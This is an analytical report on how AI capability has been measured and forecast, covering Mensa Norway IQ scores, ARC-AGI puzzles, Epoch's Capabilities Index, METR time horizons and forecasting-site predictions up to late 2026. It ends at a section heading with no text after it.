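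Khoja, who co-wrote the original paper, thinks that most of GPT-5's missing reasoning points come from poor vision. He and Hiscott cite an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI grid puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse on them, though people would hardly notice the difference. This is reasonable evidence that reading the grid was part of the problem, but a bigger grid makes the input longer, which can also affect reasoning.

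### Objections to the total

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets mathematics make up for having no memory. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages:

score = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s is the score for each ability, and p controls how much a weak ability drags the total down. Take a system with scores of 100 and 25. The ordinary average (p = 1) is 62.5. At p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the score is 50, and at p = −1 it is 40. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5. (The calculation starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, where the current version of *A Definition of AGI* has 57.)

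The objection is a good one, but the score of 24 depends heavily on how zeros are replaced. A single zero would make the whole score zero when p is 0 or below, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. Replacing it with 1 per cent of full marks would give GPT-5 about 36. Nobody can measure an ability precisely enough to choose between those two replacements. Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 got roughly 10 to 18 per cent there, but there is no reason to expect percentages from unrelated tests to match.

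Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the main point. They write that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. Equal weights make speed count as much as reasoning, for example, but a user might care about one far more than the other.

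It is also unclear how GPT-5's 57 per cent compares with a typical adult's score. Full marks require mastery of all ten areas, which the researchers say is more than a college degree implies, so many educated adults would presumably score below 100. A group of adults would have to take the same tasks to provide a comparison. Graders could also disagree, because they choose the tasks and have no manual as strict as a psychologist's.

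*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with fixing the ten areas in advance, so that a developer can't pick the ones its model is good at. It also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it for each task. This matters for self-run tests because a chatbot that answers well when asked could get the same score as an agent that works through the whole list by itself.

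A more basic doubt about all these tests is whether they measure the same abilities in machines as in people. Decades of data show that performance on digit repetition reflects something about a person's memory, but there is no comparable evidence for machines. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's abilities have the same structure as those of a human brain. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce the problem by testing many narrow skills, so that a model is less able to rely on strengths in other areas. That helps, but a model can still pass a narrow test in a way that no person would.

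GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its profile is more than a year old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no later scoring by other researchers has turned up. Newer models would probably earn some of the points GPT-5 missed, especially on matrix puzzles, where the best models' scores on the original pictures rose sharply by April 2026. When AI Frontiers reposted Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja added that newer models had made him more confident of rapid progress, but he didn't score any of them.

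## How fast scores have risen

The best reported score on Mensa Norway's public test rose from just over 100 in March 2024 to the official maximum of 145 by April 2026. On TrackingAI's offline test, the record rose from 116 in April 2025 to 136 in July 2026. But IQ points are a poor unit for measuring how fast AI is improving, and the public test can no longer show improvement. Measures with higher ceilings suggest that progress sped up during 2024 and has been fast but fairly steady since then.

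### The record scores by date

| Date | Best public score | Best offline score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Just over 100 (Claude 3) | No offline test yet |
| September 2024 | About 120 (o1) | o1 led, score not reported |
| April 2025 | 136 (o3) | 116 (o3) |
| September 2025 | About 140 | About 125 |
| Around November 2025 | No new record reported | At least 126 (Grok-4) |
| December 2025 | 147 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | No new record reported |
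| April 2026 | 150 (GPT-5.4 Pro), or 145 on the official scale | No new record reported |
| Late April 2026 or soon after | No new record possible | 130 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| July 2026 | No new record possible | 136 (GPT-5.6) |

The September 2024 score is from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, o1 got 25 of the 35 public puzzles right, which is an IQ of 121 at Lott's rate of 3 points per correct answer. It also kept its lead over the other models on Lott's new offline test, but the article gives only an overall estimate of 100 to 120, with no separate offline score.

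The September 2025 scores are approximate figures that Jaš reported. For the next row, IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* doesn't make clear which test the 126 came from, but Aigazine identifies it as the offline score and gives 136 for the public test. The IBTimes UK headline implies that Gemini 3 Pro was ahead, so the true record may have been a few points higher.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after the last offline score in the table, so the current best may be above 136.

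Llama 4 Maverick's scores help show whether TrackingAI's testing became more generous, which would also raise scores. Meta published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the model can't have changed. It scored 106 on the public test in April 2025, 107 in December and 110 in April 2026. That 4-point drift in a year is small compared with the rise in the record. GPT-4o's score moved more, from 95 in April 2025 to 91 in June and 109 in December, but OpenAI can update a model without renaming it, which may explain some of that movement.

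### When a model first reached 130 offline

Reports disagree about this date, partly because some count a score of exactly 130 and others don't.

The earliest claim is in an undated article by Sergey Diakov that was online by March 2026. Diakov writes that an AI system had reached Mensa level on the offline test for the first time and was outscoring 98 per cent of people, which corresponds to an IQ of about 131. He names neither the system nor its score. It could plausibly be Gemini 3 Pro, since that system had apparently already scored above Grok-4's 126, but this is a guess.

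The first named model with a reported score of 130 is GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026. The score comes from Money.bg's list. The model's doubtful 73 on the public test is no reason to distrust the 130, because a fault in collecting answers would lower a score.

In July 2026, ETtoday reported that GPT-5.6 was the first model to score above 130, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 next at exactly 130. *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that flagship models had been stuck at 130 for the past year.

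These accounts are consistent if a model reached 130 by spring 2026, possibly during the previous winter, and GPT-5.6 was the first to exceed 130. The difference between 130 and 131 is well within the noise. The score of 136 was the first offline score clearly above Mensa's threshold, assuming the offline scale is right.

### Why IQ points are a poor measure of speed

The offline record rose by 20 points in the 15 months from April 2025 to July 2026, or 16 points a year. If each of the two scores is uncertain by about 2 points, the rate could easily be from 14 to 18 points a year. The public record rose by about 35 points in the 13 months from Claude 3 to o3, or 32 a year, and then by 11 points in the eight months to GPT-5.2 Pro, or about 16 a year.

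A record is also the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to be slightly too high. If four models are equally good, the highest of their scores will be, on average, about one standard error above their true level. TrackingAI can therefore raise the record a little just by testing more models. This matters less for GPT-5.6, because several versions scored 136.

A bigger problem is that IQ points measure a test-taker's rank among people, not how much ability they have. About one person in 7 scores above 116, one in 24 above 126 and one in 120 above 136. A model that goes from 116 to 126 overtakes 10 per cent of people, but the next 10 points move it past only another 3 per cent. Neither figure measures how much better the model has become at solving puzzles.

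The scale also flattens near the top of a test. In this invented example, a model's odds of getting a puzzle right double every three months. Each correct answer adds 3 IQ points, and the scale is extended beyond 145.

| Months | Odds of a right answer | Average right out of 35 | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 17.5 | 99 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 23.3 | 116 |
| 6 | 4 to 1 | 28.0 | 130 |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 31.1 | 139 |
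| 12 | 16 to 1 | 32.9 | 145 |
| 15 | 32 to 1 | 33.9 | 148 |

The model improves at the same rate throughout, but its IQ rises 17 points in the first three months and only 3 in the last three. Someone who saw only the IQ scores would conclude that progress was stopping.

When the real public records are converted to odds in the same way, the apparent slowdown from 32 points a year to 16 disappears. Claude 3 got about 18 puzzles right, so its odds of solving a puzzle were roughly even. The odds were 2.5 to 1 for o1, 6 to 1 for o3 and about 25 to 1 for GPT-5.2 Pro, if Lott did extend the scale upwards at 3 points per answer. They multiplied by about 2.4 in the first six months, 2.4 in the next seven and 4 in the eight after that.

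This doesn't prove that progress was steady. GPT-5.2 Pro missed only one or two puzzles per sitting, so one more mistake would greatly change its odds. Memorised answers could also have produced the same pattern.

Another way to avoid the ceiling problem is to count how many models score highly. In June 2025, Voronoi ranked 24 entries on the public test, and only o3 was above 130. In Ekonomim's list from April 2026, 11 of the 26 entries scored 130 or more. Some models appear twice, once for a test in words and once for a test in pictures, but high scores had become common.

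### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. When models get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, a harder one can separate them, and models tested on both link the two benchmarks. The index therefore has no fixed maximum, but Epoch has to keep finding harder benchmarks.

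Epoch set the ECI scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. The scores are unrelated to human norms, although they look like IQ scores.

| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 159 |
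| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |

The last score is from Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. The others are from an analysis of data up to 1 September, in which Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores of reasoning models that set a record on release. The line rises 14 points a year. It predicts a score of about 165 for a record-setting model released in early September 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly above the line and well inside the interval.

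GPT-5.4 Pro reached the maximum score on the picture puzzles in Mensa Norway's public IQ test in spring 2026. The best ECI score has risen by about 8 points since that model came out, but the IQ test can't measure any of this gain because the model had already reached its maximum score.

The offline IQ test and ECI don't always rank models in the same order. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 136 to 130 on the offline IQ test, but their ECI scores are almost the same, at 161.1 and 161.7. Claude Fable 5 has a slightly higher ECI than both but scored only 130 offline. GPT-5.6 Sol may be unusually good at matrix puzzles, or the six-point gap on the IQ test may be partly noise.

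### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. Its researchers give a model many tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50 per cent. The model itself may take more or less time than that to do the task.

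In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon as "at least 16 hours". That is at least sixteen times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or at least four doublings in about 13 months.

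This scale has an advantage over IQ points, because two hours is twice as long as one hour. But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this test has also become too easy for the best models. A correction in March 2026 reduced recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. An error of that size would be small compared with four doublings, but METR's figures can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down since then.

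### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI grid puzzles are the most similar to matrix tests among the main AI benchmarks. In the first two versions, the test-taker has to build the answer grid cell by cell, so guessing is almost useless, unlike on a multiple-choice test with six options.

Models took four years to go from 0 to 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 before o3's big jump in December 2024, as Chollet pointed out in the statement that Willison reposted. In spring 2025, o3 scored only about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder rules. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 was above 90 per cent on both versions, according to Alberto's post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

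ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People find the games fairly easy, but the best model scored about 0.5 per cent at launch. Alberto reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in July, ARC Prize verified a score of about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

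ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's score in September depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it plays, and 99.9 per cent with another that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

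The 62.7 is the right figure for measuring the trend, because ARC Prize uses the standard harness for like-for-like comparisons. Even with this lower score, the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months is far steeper than anything in the IQ scores. The 99.9 is still relevant to what a complete system can do, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites it when describing the model as close to the maximum. Both scores came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference between them can't be progress over time.

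### What drove the gains

The first big cause is reasoning training. A developer gives a model problems whose answers a program can check, has it write out many attempts, and adjusts it to make the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek's models allow an unusually clean comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models, because DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind V3. V3 came out in late December 2024 with an ECI of 133, and R1 followed less than a month later with 140. That seven-point difference equalled about a year's progress for the best non-reasoning models at the time. The difference in IQ scores is less clear. R1 led V3 by 109 to 103 on the public test in December 2025, but by only 112 to 111 the following April, perhaps because DeepSeek had updated V3 in the meantime.

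A model can also do more computation on each question. In December 2025, Analytics Vidhya listed the standard GPT-5.2 at 126 on the public test, the Thinking version at 141 and the Pro version at 147. OpenAI designed the Thinking and Pro versions to work longer on a problem, so extra reasoning probably explains much of the 21-point gap. OpenAI may also have trained the versions differently.

The returns from extra computation can be modest. When o3 used 172 times as much computation on ARC-AGI-1, its score rose from 75.7 to 87.5 per cent. That nearly halved its errors, but each doubling of computation added an average of only about 1.6 percentage points. If developers had relied solely on more computation per question, scores would have risen slowly and at great expense.

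Better vision raises scores most on the picture versions. On Mensa Norway's picture version, OpenAI's Thinking model rose from 111 (GPT-5.2, December 2025) to 139 (GPT-5.4, April 2026), while its score on the version in words fell from 141 to 133. Over the same period, the picture score of Google's Pro model rose from 123 to 132, while its score in words stayed at 141. These picture gains therefore had little to do with better reasoning about puzzles described in words.

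Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest something similar. ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.6, which Alberto quotes, found that the model almost always understood the scene and the basic mechanics of a game. It failed later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a long plan. By July 2026, perception was apparently no longer its main weakness on these simple pictures.

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much each cause contributed. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's results to both pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of data) and reinforcement learning (the method behind reasoning training). Contamination and practice on similar puzzles could also have raised some scores, especially on the public test.

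### Has progress accelerated?

The best evidence that scores are rising faster is a break in the trend of Epoch AI's index. Epoch found that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, while the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models.

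Reasoning training may not explain all of the acceleration. In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the change came in April 2024, five months before o1 was released, and that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since then. But the exact month is uncertain because so few models set records.

METR's results also suggest that progress has sped up. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the time horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a longer recent doubling time of roughly four months, still much shorter than the long-run average.

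Progress appears to have accelerated even more sharply on the ARC-AGI tests, perhaps partly because developers paid little attention to the first version in its early years, while the later versions were well-known targets from the start. Models needed about five years to do well on the first version, little more than a year on the second and less than six months to pass 60 per cent on the third. A commenter on Alberto's post argued that developers saturate each version by creating large sets of similar games and training on them. If so, the shorter times partly reflect how quickly companies can prepare for a new test. The commenter offered no evidence that any company had done this for ARC-AGI-3, but the possibility is a good reason not to rely on one benchmark.

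There is much less evidence that progress has accelerated again since late 2024. The best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, a difference too small to be meaningful.

The offline IQ scores don't show a second acceleration either. The record rose by about 9 points in the five months to September 2025 and then by 11 in the next ten. This looks like a slowdown, but the evidence is weak because it relies on two rounded scores from September and the scale may flatten at the top. Diakov claims that offline scores are accelerating, because the best model had scored 92 two years before one reached Mensa level. His figures give a rise of about 19 points a year, slightly more than the 16 a year from April 2025 to July 2026, so they don't support his claim.

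Whether AI progress is speeding up also depends on the unit. If a model's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by one hour when it goes from one hour to two, and by eight hours in the same amount of time when it goes from eight to sixteen. Progress is then accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. People who disagree about whether it is speeding up may be looking at the same results on different scales.

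## Forecasting the next step, and how earlier forecasts fared

Maxim Lott's forecasts about AI and IQ tests were too cautious for Mensa Norway's public test, while an analyst's forecast about a much harder exam was far too optimistic. For whole IQ tests, the next milestones depend mostly on whether somebody runs the test properly and publishes the result, because current models can probably already pass three of the four versions.

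### Lott's two forecasts

Lott based his first forecast, in March 2024, on three generations of Anthropic's Claude. According to Best of AI's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024), Claude 1 scored 64 with the puzzles described in words, Claude 2 scored 82 and Claude 3 scored 101. Lott expected a model to get every question right in 4 to 10 years (2028 to 2034). According to Iantoons, in *Cartoon*, he thought that model would be Claude 6.

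The steps between generations average 18.5 points. If they continued, Claude 4 would score about 120, Claude 5 about 138 and Claude 6 about 157. Even on Lott's extended scale, answering all 35 questions correctly would earn less than 157. Claude 4 Opus scored 118 in June 2025, so extrapolating by generation worked well for at least one more step.

The forecast dates were too late. CryptoSlate reported a score of 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, only two years after the forecast. That score is an average of seven sittings. If Lott extended the scale upwards at 3 points per answer, at least four of those sittings must have had every answer right.

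Lott also said he wouldn't consider AI able to "take over the world" until it could answer every question without special accommodations, such as having the pictures described. By April 2026 a model had come close to that too, since Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) lists the picture version of GPT-5.4 Pro at 145.

He made his second forecast in September 2024, after o1 had scored about 120. The Deep Dive quotes it: "We should start seeing AIs breaking 140 IQ in 2026." Two versions of GPT-5.2 scored above 140 on the public test in December 2025, slightly earlier than he forecast.

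Lott's forecast has not yet come true on the offline test, as far as anyone has reported. The highest score is the 136 that ETtoday reported for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. No higher score seems to have appeared by late November, although GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months. The offline test is the fairer one for grading this forecast, and the July score was 4 points below what Lott predicted, though a few weeks of 2026 remain.

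### A harder exam, and a forecast that was too fast

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. One example is how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports (Riemer and Peter, *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, 2026). In February 2025 the analyst Downing wrote that the exam "could be saturated within the next 12 months" (Fortune, 2025). A year later the best score was 38.3 per cent, from Gemini 3 Pro (Good Judgment Open, *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026*, 2026). By September 2026 the best score on the text-only questions was 61.4 per cent.

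Downing reasoned that models might improve on this exam as quickly as weaker models had on earlier academic tests. He wasn't badly wrong about the pace. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini got 13 per cent of the text questions right, according to Manifold's *Before what year will Al achieve 95% or higher score* (2025). Going from 13 to 38.3 per cent multiplies the odds of a right answer by about four. On Mensa Norway's test, the record odds rose nearly sixfold in the 13 months from Claude 3 to o3.

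The starting points were very different, though. Claude 3 already got half the Mensa puzzles right, while o3-mini got about an eighth of the exam questions. To reach 90 per cent from there, a model's odds have to rise sixtyfold, which takes almost three years at a factor of four a year. (This is a rough comparison, because the 13 per cent is for text questions only.)

A jump just before the forecast may also have made progress look faster than it was. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, had scored 26.6 per cent, twice o3-mini's score. Adding web access can produce a gain like that once, but not every few months.

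Forecasters on public sites were also too optimistic about this exam. On Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, 14 people predicted the best score before 2026 in *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025). Their median was 64.6 per cent, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 50.6 to 75.1 per cent. On Manifold, where people bet on future events, traders did better at first. In May 2025, traders in *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* thought 30–40 per cent was the most likely range for the end of the year and gave it a 22 per cent chance. By August, they had cut that chance to 13 per cent and favoured scores between 40 and 60 per cent. The 38.3 per cent reported in early February 2026 suggests that they had moved away from the right range, though Manifold uses a different leaderboard to settle the bets.

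### Forecasts that were too slow

By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, found in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress on benchmarks in general by a lot.

Around May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* gave a 16 per cent chance that a model would match the human baseline on the ARC-AGI-3 games by the end of the year. One trader put it below 1 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the harness that used OpenAI's own features. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

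The doubters could still win their bets. A commenter on the Manifold page wrote that the human baseline is "literally 100%", and 99.9 falls just short of that. With the standard harness, the score was only 62.7 per cent at the highest reasoning setting, and ARC Prize measured 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting. A forecast about a model's score should therefore specify the harness and the settings, or people may disagree about whether it was right even when they agree on the results.

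Tests with clear marking also seem easier for AI than open-ended work. One forecaster predicted that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got full marks that July (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). A more ambitious prediction, that a model would turn one paragraph of instructions into ten hours of excellent text adventure, had not come true when the forecaster checked.

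### Questions about IQ tests on forecasting sites

The most relevant question, Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve a 98th percentile score or higher* (2020), is about "a Mensa admission test" and dates from March 2020, when no chatbot could have attempted one. When the question had 103 forecasters, the median date was 3 December 2025. By July 2025 it had 105, and the median was 26 January 2026, with a middle range from November 2024 to January 2028.

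If "admission" is read loosely, o3 reached the threshold nine months before the median date by scoring 136 on Mensa Norway's home test. But that test doesn't admit anyone to Mensa, and there is no public record of an AI system taking a supervised test, so no AI system has reached the threshold on a strict reading. The question was still open in July 2025, three months after o3's score, and the median date was still in the future. Many of the forecasters therefore either thought the score didn't count or hadn't updated their forecasts.

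Another Metaculus user, isinlor (2020), asked in *Will early 2020 AI solve at least 20% of previously unseen IQ-test* whether the AI systems of the time could solve at least a fifth of a set of new IQ-style tasks. Forecasters gave this a 99 per cent chance, and the answer was yes within about two months. However, a question that closes so soon is a weak test of forecasting skill.

Forecasts that AI will reach a very high IQ, such as 200, have a different problem, because no test can show whether they came true. In the comments on Manifold's *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?*, one user objected that an IQ is basically a percentile written another way, so doubling it makes no sense. Another comment mentions a debate about whether an IQ above roughly 160 can mean anything.

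### A straight line and an S-shaped curve

Many forecasts extend a straight line through past scores, which works until the line gets near the maximum score. An S-shaped curve rises slowly, then quickly, and flattens as it approaches a limit.

Take the three record scores on the public test that were available in April 2025. Claude 3 got about 18 of the 35 puzzles right in March 2024, o1 got 25 six months later and o3 got about 30 after 13 months. These are the best-fitting line and curve, with months counted from March 2024:

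straight line: right answers = 18.5 + 0.92 × months

S-shaped curve: right answers = 35 ÷ (1 + e^(−(0.078 + 0.133 × months)))

Both come within one answer of all three scores, so nobody could have chosen between them on fit alone, but their forecasts soon become very different. The last column converts the reported IQs into numbers of answers, at 3 IQ points per answer.

| Date | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Reported record |
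|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 35.1 | 32.3 | 31.3 |
| December 2025 | 37.8 | 33.1 | 33.7 |
| April 2026 | 41.5 | 33.9 | 34.7 |

The straight line predicts more right answers than there are questions. The curve is never off by more than one answer, which is better than should be expected from three points. It also has the advantage of a known maximum of 35. But it assumes that the odds of a right answer keep doubling about every five months, so it would also be wrong if that trend changed.

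In his article about the offline scores, Diakov warns of "Exponential Slope Blindness", meaning that people fail to notice compounding progress until it is far along. The warning is fair for quantities that can keep growing, such as the length of the tasks that models complete. But a test has a limited number of questions, so its scores can't compound for long, and people who expect them to will overestimate the next score.

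The two methods also give different dates for a perfect score. The straight line reaches 35 in September 2025. The curve only approaches 35, so it's better to estimate when a model would have an even chance of a perfect score. If all the puzzles are equally hard, that requires a 98 per cent chance on each one, which the curve reaches in about August 2026.

A model is also much more likely to produce one perfect paper than to produce one every time. If it gets each puzzle right 99 per cent of the time, it has a 70 per cent chance of a perfect paper but only a 9 per cent chance of seven in a row. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of reliability, which Levytam's *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (2026) describes as a set of simple questions that models have to answer consistently across retries and slight variations. The best of the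 18 models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none was right every time, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026). Forecasters who predict that a model will get "all the questions right" should therefore specify whether one perfect paper is enough.

Scores can still rise quickly near the maximum. In July 2025 the best score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 88.4 per cent. Traders on Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025) gave a 67 per cent chance that a model would first reach 95 per cent in 2026. Rising from 88.4 to 95 per cent means cutting the errors by more than half, or multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 2.5. If those odds rise fourfold a year, this takes about eight months.

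The maximum score on the offline IQ test is unknown, which makes forecasting harder. Over 15 months, the record rose from 116 to about 125, then 130, then 136. A straight line through these scores rises about 15 points a year and reaches 140 in about November 2026. An S-shaped curve with an assumed maximum of 145 reaches 140 in spring 2027. For December 2026, the line predicts 141 and the curve 138, which are too close for a single noisy score to show which is right. If the test's maximum is 136, as the identical scores for several GPT-5.6 versions might suggest, no model will ever score 140.

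A straight line is a better choice for a scale without a fixed maximum, such as Epoch AI's index. On that index, it predicted GPT-6 Astra's score to within about two points. The index's scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a range from 159 to 165.

### The outlook for each version of the test

A result may be missing because no system can achieve it or because nobody has tried it and written it up, so the table gives separate estimates for ability and publication. These estimates are the writer's own judgement, not the product of a survey or statistical model. For the first three versions, success means an IQ of at least 130 on Mensa Norway's home test under the strict rules. For the two forms of the full battery, it means finishing with any valid score.

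| Version | A system from late 2026 could do it | Published by end of 2027 | Published by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles described in words | 95–99% | 35–55% | 45–70% |
| Original pictures sent by a script | 90–97% | 60–80% | 75–90% |
| Test the system runs itself | 70–90% | 50–75% | 75–90% |
| Nonmotor Index over a video call | 50–75% | 5–20% | 30–55% |
| Full-scale IQ with blocks and pencil | 3–10% | 1–4% | 10–25% |

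By April 2026, several models had already scored above 130 on puzzles described in words, though not under the strict rules. The publication estimate is low because the best models can now read the pictures, so few people have a reason to write 35 careful descriptions.

**Original pictures.** TrackingAI is very close to meeting the strict rules. It would mainly need to set the retry rule in advance and publish a complete log of one sitting. The estimate applies only to Mensa Norway's own puzzles and would be lower for newly drawn ones with unfamiliar rules.

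The evidence that AI agents can take a whole test on their own has become stronger since the June 2026 results on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on those tasks and took about 40 minutes on each, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI measured the times in simulations and the scores may include partial credit, but an agent this good should be able to complete a test of 35 multiple-choice questions on one website.

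The 25-minute limit is more likely to lower an agent's score than to stop it from finishing. The standard GPT-5.2 scored at least 15 points lower than the versions that reasoned for longer, and an agent with about 43 seconds per puzzle may have to work more like the standard version. Newer models are better, but the time limit is the main reason the estimate isn't above 90 per cent. The website could also block automated visitors, or an agent could spoil the attempt by searching for the answers.

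Anyone can try it without a laboratory or special permission, so a lack of interest is the most likely cause of delay. A usable forecasting question could borrow from Manifold's *Will Al achieve 85% or higher on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark*, which rules out "any human intervention, external assistance" and existing sets of solutions. One version would be "By 31 December 2027, will someone publish a continuous screen recording of an AI agent opening Mensa Norway's home test, submitting it within 25 minutes without human help or web search, and scoring at least 130?"

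**The Nonmotor Index.** Chatbots have been able to do the verbal subtests for years. When the psychologist who wrote in Scientific American asked ChatGPT to define words, its answers earned full marks. Newer models are also much better at picture puzzles. But nobody has yet shown a single system that listens to an examiner, looks at the test pages and answers for the whole session.

Access to the test is probably the harder part. The questions would normally pass through an AI company's servers, and a publisher that wants an edition to last ten years or more has good reason to refuse access. Researchers could reduce the risk of a leak by running a model with published weights on their own computer, though it might score lower than the best commercial models. Ohlsson and colleagues got a licence to test ConceptNet on a children's scale, so permission is possible.

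The **full-scale IQ** also needs a robot that can arrange coloured blocks and copy symbols with a pencil. Engineers could build a separate machine for each of these two subtests, but an examiner would have to decide whether the machines count as part of the test-taker. A general-purpose robot that follows the spoken instructions would be more convincing and will take longer.

The robot wouldn't have to be good at either subtest. Suppose it gets the lowest mark, 1, on both, and the model gets 19 on the other five. If scores on the seven subtests have an average correlation of 0.5 in people, the total corresponds to an IQ of about 125. With 15 on the other five, the IQ would be about 107.

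A slowdown in AI development would affect some of these estimates more than others. Live Science reports that OpenAI has already abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A slowdown would make little difference to the estimates for the three versions of the Mensa test, because models that people can already use are probably good enough. It could delay the robot version by years if it also slowed work on robots, while a prize for the first valid full-scale IQ could bring that version forward.

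## What it means when a model reaches the top of a human test

When a model scores 136 on an IQ test, news reports often conclude that it is more intelligent than 99 per cent of people. The arithmetic is fine, since only about one person in 120 scores higher. But the conclusion follows only if three other things are true:

- The test measures general intelligence in people.
- It measures the same thing in models.
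- A model with a high score will therefore do well on other mental tasks.

The claim about people is fairly well supported. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests. When psychologists build two sets of tests independently, the factors from them correlate at more than 0.95. The factor also predicts how people do in education and at work. Psychologists still disagree about its cause. Some think it is a single capacity, such as brain efficiency, while others think the tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

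However, one short test is only a rough measure of this factor. Suppose that scores on a set of picture puzzles correlate with g at 0.7, an invented but plausible figure. People who score 136 on the puzzles would then average 100 + 0.7 × 36 ≈ 125 for g on the same scale, which is in the top 5 per cent. The headline would therefore overstate g, on average, even when the test-taker is a person.

### A general factor across models

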